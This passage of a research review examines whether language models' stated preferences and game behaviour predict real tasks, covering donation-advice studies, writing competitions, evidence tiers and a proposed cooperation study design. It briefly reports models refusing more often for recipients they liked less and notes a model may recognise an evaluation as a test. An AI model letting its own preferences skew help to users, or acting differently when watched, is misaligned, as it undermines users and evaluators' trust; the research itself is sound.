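In separate conversations, the researchers then posed as users who wanted advice about donations, and the models recommended the recipients they preferred. When the user asked them to choose between two recipients, the correlations with the preference ranking were between 0.94 and 0.98. These correlations are higher than the agreement between the two measures of preference, probably because both the advice and the preference score came from choices between pairs. Advice on how to divide $100,000 is a stricter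 test because it uses a different format, and the correlations there were still between 0.80 and 0.91.

The models also refused more often when the request involved recipients they liked less, although nobody had told them to act on their preferences. This is solid evidence that a model's stated preferences can predict what it tells users. But giving advice is close to stating a preference. The prompt for choices between two recipients also described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged the models to use their own views.

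Results can also depend on how the researcher asks for the preference. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) criticises the common practice of making a model choose between two options. A model with no preference still has to pick one, so a slight bias towards a word or position looks like a value.

### Advice, essays and agent tasks

Slama and colleagues found much weaker links when a preference would have to affect how well a model works. They gave the same five models reading questions and told them that correct answers would win money for a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate when the money went to recipients they preferred, one showed the opposite tendency and two showed no relationship. For the model with the strongest link, accuracy ranged only from 88.9% to 89.5%. In harder tasks that required tools, including 16 cybersecurity exercises, the recipient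 made no significant difference. However, they compared only ten recipients and say they could have missed a small effect.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, designed a larger test around writing. Seven models first made many choices between pairs of outcomes, such as saving a number of lives in one country or another, or adopting one policy or another. The researchers fitted a score to each outcome so that a larger difference in scores meant a more predictable choice. The scores correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices, so by this standard the models' preferences were very coherent.

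The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and translated texts from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. In each pair of prompts, one outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking and the other from the bottom third. Three other models judged which text was better without seeing the outcomes. A second set of comparisons showed whether the models could improve their work at all:

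| Difference between the two prompts | Text expected to be affected | How often judges preferred it | Tests with a clear improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred or less preferred outcome | Preferred outcome | 51.2% | 0 of 28 |
| Strong appeal to make an effort, or none | Appeal | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | "World-class" | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |
| Harmful outcome or no sponsor | Harmful outcome | 40.5% | Not applicable |

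The 95% interval for the first row runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so any overall effect of the models' preferences on quality is small. The results of the appeal to effort show that the models had room to improve and that the judges could recognise better work, which rules out some easy explanations for the null result.

The models wrote worse texts when winning would have funded something harmful, which complicates the conclusion that consequences don't motivate them. However, partial refusals that the researchers' filters missed could also have lowered the quality. A strong aversion from training may affect a model's work even when a mild preference between two acceptable outcomes does not. The scenario was also rather implausible. In an online discussion of the study, *do llms have desires*, one participant said it is hard to tell a model that lives depend on an essay while staying realistic.

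Both of these studies began with stated preferences, so neither shows whether a score from a game predicts work on a realistic task. Predicting held-out games of the same kind, as Pechon-Elkins and Chun did for bluffing, is a different and easier problem. For a direct test, researchers would measure many models' cooperation across several games and framings, then give the models ordinary jobs with the same conflict of interest. For example, two agents could share a computing budget that runs out if both take as much as they want. The researchers would have to publish their predictions before running the jobs and show that game scores predict behaviour on them better than simpler information, such as the model's developer or its general ability.

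### The dispute about experiments with people

Economists have argued for years about whether games predict how people behave elsewhere. Steven Levitt and John List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?*, warn that laboratory results may exaggerate how much people care about others. Participants know that someone is watching them, the stakes are usually small, and the people who volunteer may not be typical. The context of a decision also affects which norms people apply, so they may apply different norms in a laboratory than elsewhere.

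Matteo Galizzi and Daniel Navarro-Martinez (2019) tested whether behaviour in games predicts behaviour outside them in *On the External Validity of Social Preference Games*. The same people played several standard games, had chances to give or help in real situations, and reported how they had behaved in the past. Their choices in the games explained both the real and the reported behaviour poorly.

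Colin Camerer replied to Levitt and List in *The Promise and Success of Lab-Field Generalizability in Experimental Economics* (2015). He argues that most experiments aim to establish general principles about how incentives and rules affect behaviour, and that it is a mistake to judge each one by how well it matches a particular setting. He finds that laboratory and field results usually agree well when researchers deliberately design the laboratory task to resemble the field setting.

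The two positions conflict less than the tone of the debate suggests. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez asked whether a person's score in an abstract game predicts that person's conduct in a very different situation. Camerer's best cases compare closely matched situations, and often look at groups rather than individuals. Reliability also matters, because a single opportunity to help a stranger is a noisy measure of helpfulness and would correlate weakly with even a perfect test.

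Some measures of preference have a better record with people. Abels and colleagues point out that researchers trust the established tests because their scores are reliable and predict choices with real money at stake. But the same tests poorly predicted how language models played the three dilemmas. An argument that a model will cooperate at work because cooperative people do would therefore rely on a link that is often weak in people and that researchers have yet to establish for models.

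Camerer's condition of a close match is easier to meet with a model than with a person. An experimenter can copy the instructions, documents and tools that a deployed agent receives and change only the payoffs, but she can't recreate a person's job in a laboratory so closely. Levitt and List's concern about being watched still applies, because a model may recognise even a careful copy as a test. She can check for this by comparing the agent's choices in the copy with its logged choices in the same situations in deployment.

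## How much evidence does each kind of claim need?

A researcher looking for ideas for new experiments can use a result that may turn out to be an artifact of the prompt, but a government that wants to know whether a new rule will make people cooperate needs much better evidence. Several recent proposals use this difference to set standards for what a study must show to support each kind of claim.

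### Levels of claim

Ye and colleagues distinguish three kinds of claim, each needing more evidence than the last. An exploratory claim illustrates a possible pattern or suggests a hypothesis. It needs only modest evidence, but the researcher should still show that the result doesn't depend on a single prompt, random seed or model. A mechanism claim explains why something happens, for example that players stop cooperating because they remember earlier defections. It should also hold under changes to the characters, memory, rules of interaction and measures. A policy claim evaluates an intervention and needs the strongest evidence, because readers may take a simulated effect for a prediction about real people.

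Ye and colleagues don't say how many prompts or models each level requires. Bin Tareaf gives exact criteria in SILICA, which grades each claim in one of three tiers:

| Tier | What the claim has to satisfy |
|---|---|
| 1. Exploratory | The result appears with the baseline prompt in at least one model. |
| 2. Robust | In at least three model families, the effect also keeps its direction in at least 80% of the tested conditions. It does not reverse in the divergent-payoff variant. |
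| 3. Transferable | The result also matches the human anchor within a margin set in advance, and the transcripts fit the mechanism found in people. |

The margins are 5 percentage points for ultimatum offers and dictator giving, 7 for the trust game and 10 for public goods contributions. The first tier is more lenient than the lowest level in TRAILS because it requires only one model with one prompt.

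Only convention formation in the naming game reached the second tier, and nothing reached the third. Bin Tareaf concludes that current groups of models support "exploratory claims and no more". His criteria are clear enough for other researchers to apply, but several are debatable.

Convention formation passed the second tier with the minimum of three families: Qwen3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2. Alibaba makes the first two. If "family" meant "developer", there would be only two, and no finding would have passed that tier.

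The payoff criterion is also doubtful in this case. Conventions did not reverse when agreement was no longer rewarded. SILICA counts this as support for the finding, but it could also be a sign of recall. A better criterion would state in advance how each change of payoffs should affect behaviour, and a model would pass only if its behaviour matched.

The third tier suits only one of the claims that researchers draw from games, the claim that a model can serve as a surrogate for people, because only that claim requires the model to match them. A well-supported claim about a disposition or a strategic skill could therefore never be "transferable" in Bin Tareaf's sense. The anchors are also narrow, since three of the seven come from a single experiment each and most of the participants were from Western, educated and fairly rich populations.

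### What the researcher decided in advance

Thresholds are more convincing when a researcher chooses them before seeing the results. In a preregistration, the researcher publishes the hypotheses, methods and analyses before collecting data, so that readers can tell planned tests from later ones. Bin Tareaf deposited his plan, the human anchors and his analysis code publicly on 15 August 2026, about three hours before the first run. The plan included the equivalence margins and the main outcome for each game, but not the three tiers. He did not convert the deposit into a frozen registration.

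He discloses both facts, and nothing suggests that he adjusted the tiers to reach a particular verdict. But a single finding passes the rule by the smallest possible margin, so the rule would be more convincing if he had set it beforehand.

His conclusion also doesn't settle the question for frontier models, because he tested only small ones. Even for small models, a conclusion can quickly become outdated. Qwen1.5-7B cooperated in 7% of prisoner's dilemma rounds, while its successor of the same size, Qwen2.5-7B, cooperated in all of them.

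### The audit card

Ye and colleagues leave the thresholds to the researcher but prescribe a procedure, the Social Simulation Audit Card. It has five steps:

1. State the claim and the property that has to survive the audit.
2. List the changes to test, and say which of them represent meaningful conditions for this claim.
3. Register the alternatives, models, number of runs and criteria before looking at the results.
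4. Report the size and uncertainty of each effect.
5. Give a verdict, limited to the conditions tested.

A claim is "robust" if it still holds after the changes. It is "scope-limited" if it holds only under some meaningful conditions, which the researcher then has to name. It is "implementation-sensitive" if it depends on a choice that should not matter, and "inconclusive" if there is not enough evidence to decide.

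Under the card, the claim that GPT-5.2 cooperates stably in the prisoner's dilemma counts as implementation-sensitive, because changing the layout of the persona changed the result so much. Changing the format of the game's history moved cooperation by about 6 points, which is acceptable with a tolerance of 10 points but not with a tolerance of 5. This effect is harder to judge because Ye and colleagues had not set a tolerance. They acknowledge that their case studies are not preregistered audits.

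An audit can also give the wrong verdict. The same team simulated a social network of 100 agents and measured how strongly agents with similar opinions interacted, on a scale from −1 to 1. In the first study, showing GPT-5.2 agents more posts raised this measure by 0.030, and making agents active more often had no significant effect. In the follow-up, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, more posts raised it by only 0.001, while more activity raised it by a highly significant 0.068. Chance or a difference in the setup could explain the reversal. Only the follow-up corrected its *p*-values for the number of tests, so false alarms were more likely in the first study. An important audit verdict therefore also needs a replication.

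### Comparing models with people and correcting them

The follow-up also acknowledges that robustness is only one part of validity. A simulation could give the same wrong prediction about people under every prompt, and only a comparison with human data would reveal the error.

In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways to use simulated answers from language models. In a heuristic check, researchers show that a model resembles people in one setting and then use it in place of people in a related one. In statistical calibration, they collect human and simulated answers to the same questions, measure the model's errors, and correct the final estimate for those errors.

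Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, ran an unusually careful heuristic check. They had 522 people rate the accuracy of political headlines, some with an AI-generated credibility label. They then gave three models the same headlines along with descriptions of the participants, and ran the same statistical analysis on all the answers. On a scale from 0 to 10, people rated headlines that favoured their own side 0.50 points higher than those that favoured the other side. GPT-5.2 reproduced 86% of this gap, Gemma 2 reproduced 36%, and Llama 3.2 showed no gap. The labels shifted ratings in people and in all three models, but they accounted for about 17% of the variation in Llama's ratings and 0.3% in people's. Hoq and Weninger conclude that researchers have to establish agreement between models and people separately for each hypothesis.

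Even a model that passes such a check can fail on the next question. Hullman and colleagues, drawing on work by Ludwig and colleagues, give two conditions for simply replacing people with a model. The first is that the training data must not include the experiments that the researcher wants to generalise to. Researchers can rarely confirm this for commercial models. (They can avoid the problem if they define a population of games and test a random sample, as Manning and Horton did.)

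The second condition is that the model's errors must not distort the quantity the researcher wants to estimate. If a model overestimates cooperation among students by 5 points and underestimates it among retired people by 5, its average for equal numbers of both is right, but its estimate of the difference between them is off by 10 points. High accuracy doesn't prevent such distortion. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, cited by Hullman and colleagues, predictions were correct 90% of the time, but the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

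Calibration needs neither perfect predictions nor unbiased ones. For an average, one method uses the formula

estimate = *H* − λ(*M*₁ − *M*₂).

*H* is the average among the people in the study, *M*₁ is the model's average prediction for those same people, and *M*₂ is its average prediction for a much larger group from the same population. The weight λ (lambda) sets how much the predictions count. Suppose 45% of 200 people cooperate, and the model predicts 70% for them and 68% for 5,000 others. The model alone would give an estimate of 68%. With λ = 1, the calibrated estimate is 45 − (70 − 68) = 43%. The model overestimates cooperation by about 25 points in both predictions, so the error cancels out.

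The benefit is greater precision, and so far it has been modest. If *n* people take part, the model makes predictions for *N* others, and its predictions correlate with people's choices at *r*, then with the best λ the study is worth about

*n* / [1 − *r*² × *N*/(*N* + *n*)] people.

Hullman and colleagues report that Broska and colleagues combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones, and that the combined data were as informative as at most 11,275 human decisions. For a simple average, this gain would correspond to a correlation of about 0.35 between simulated and human decisions. Doubling the effective number of human decisions would require a correlation of 0.74. A researcher who already has enough human data to measure the model's errors may not need the model.

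Hullman and colleagues consider models less risky for exploratory work, in which simulations select hypotheses for human studies to test. But the selection may be poor. In a study they cite, by Cui and colleagues, models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects from 156 published experiments, but also found significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. If 10 out of 100 hypotheses are true and a single model has both rates, it will select about 8 true hypotheses and 75 false ones. About 10% of the selected hypotheses will then be true, the same as if they had been chosen at random. The size of a simulated effect may be more informative than its significance, but that also has to be checked against human results.

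### A study design for "model X is more cooperative than model Y"

The claim that the models are cooperative first needs a definition of "cooperative" under which a result could contradict it. Suppose the word means that a player gives up its own points when this raises the pair's total. The models make single decisions in a prisoner's dilemma whose actions are labelled with neutral letters. The prompt states the payoffs and contains no persona and no instruction to be fair or maximise points.

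Half of the prompts use the usual payoffs, and the other half exchange the 3 and the 1. Each cell gives the player's own points, then the pair's total:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Usual payoffs, partner cooperates | 3, 6 | 5, 5 |
| Usual payoffs, partner defects | 0, 5 | 1, 2 |
| Exchanged payoffs, partner cooperates | 1, 2 | 5, 5 |
| Exchanged payoffs, partner defects | 0, 5 | 3, 6 |

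Cooperating always reduces the player's own points, but it raises the pair's total with the usual payoffs and lowers it with the exchanged ones. The score is therefore the cooperation rate with the usual payoffs minus the rate with the exchanged payoffs. A model that maximises the pair's total scores 100. A model that always cooperates or always defects scores 0, and so does one that always picks the first option, as long as the order of the options varies.

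A selfish model could also score 100 if it assumed that its partner would make the same choice, because cooperating would then earn it 3 points and defecting only 1 under either set of payoffs. To make this assumption less likely, every prompt says that the other player has cooperated in half of its earlier decisions with other people.

For each model, the prompts combine:

- 50 stories, of which 25 involve business contacts and 25 involve neighbours
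- 2 orders of the options
- 2 layouts, with the payoffs in sentences or in a table
- 2 sets of payoffs
- 2 scales, with the points as above or multiplied by ten

This makes 800 prompts. Each model answers each prompt three times, which gives 2,400 decisions per model and 4,800 for the two models. In separate conversations, each model also answers four questions about the points in every combination of story and payoffs. This adds 800 replies, for a total of 5,600.

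As with the reliability of a test, more stories help far more than more runs. Suppose that X's lead over Y varies from story to story with a standard deviation of 35 points, including chance variation between runs. The average lead then has the following 95% margin of error:

| Stories | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 10 | ±25 points |
| 30 | ±13 points |
| 50 | ±10 points |
| 100 | ±7 points |

The exclusion rules have to treat both models alike. If a reply is empty or unreadable, the program asks again up to twice, then records the decision as missing. If more than 5% of either model's decisions are missing, the researcher recalculates the lead, counting each missing decision in the way that is worst for the claim. If either model gets more than one of the eight questions about a story wrong, the researcher drops the story for both.

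The researcher also has to decide how large a lead is worth calling "more cooperative". With a minimum of 10 points, these are the possible verdicts:

| Result | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The 95% interval lies entirely above 10 points, and X leads with each order, layout and scale, and in both types of story | Robust for stories of these types |
| X clearly leads in one type of story but not in the other | Scope-limited |
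| The lead changes sign when only the order or layout changes | Implementation-sensitive |
| The interval lies entirely below 10 points | Refuted |
| The interval includes 10 points | Inconclusive |

The card by Ye and colleagues has no verdict for a claim that turns out to be false, so this design adds one. With 50 stories, the claim passes if the average lead is above 20 points and fails if Y is ahead on average. Any lead between 0 and 20 is inconclusive, so a researcher who expects a small difference needs more stories. Each type has only 25 stories and a margin of about 14 points, so only a large difference between business contacts and neighbours would justify a scope-limited verdict.

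Before the first run, the researcher publicly registers the stories, the program, the exact model versions, the temperature and token limit, the exclusion rules and the table of verdicts. She tests the prompts beforehand on stories she doesn't use in the study. She can add a control later if she finds a problem in the transcripts, as Bin Tareaf did when he shuffled the names, but she has to label it as an addition.

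### Cost, sensitivity and the replacement of models

Critics are right that testing every combination of design choices is impractical. TRAILS lists 13 kinds of design choice. With three options for each, there are 3¹³ or about 1.6 million combinations, and playing 30 ten-round games between two copies of a model in every combination would take almost a billion replies. Changing one design choice at a time takes only 27 conditions and 16,200 replies, but it misses cases where the effect of one choice depends on another. Another way to look for such cases is to draw a random combination for each game. Five hundred games take only 10,000 replies, and every game provides evidence about every design choice.

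Ye and colleagues reply that no study needs a complete audit. They advise researchers to test the choices most closely related to the claimed mechanism, to try several alternatives instead of two, and to use several model families before making claims about language models in general. They also ask researchers to list what they did not test.

The design above is affordable. If a reply and its prompt take 4,000 tokens on average and a million tokens cost 10 dollars, 5,600 replies cost about 224 dollars. Writing and checking the stories costs more, because it takes perhaps 25 hours at half an hour per story. Some of the most useful controls need even fewer resources. The control that overturned Bin Tareaf's explanation of the naming game took a few hours of computation.

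Another objection is that every method is sensitive to design. Surveys depend on the wording of questions, and statistical results depend on the analyst's choices. Ye and colleagues agree but point out that other fields have developed routines for dealing with this. In a multiverse analysis, for example, researchers repeat an analysis under every reasonable set of choices and report all the results. The objection is a good reason not to reject experiments on models just because their results vary, but researchers should still measure the variation.

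Changes of model are harder to deal with. Ye and colleagues used DeepSeek V3.2 for the social network in their first study and DeepSeek V4 Flash in their second. A verdict on one version is not evidence about the next, as the two Qwen models show. But the slow part of an audit is designing it, and researchers can reuse the design. With 20 conversations at a time and a minute for each reply, the 5,600 replies would take less than five hours, so a laboratory could repeat the study on the day a new model appears.

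Researchers can guard against contamination in later rounds by holding back some of the stories, or writing new ones to the same specification for each round, and comparing the results with those from the published set. Open-weight models have an advantage here because anyone who keeps a copy can rerun the original version after the developer replaces it.
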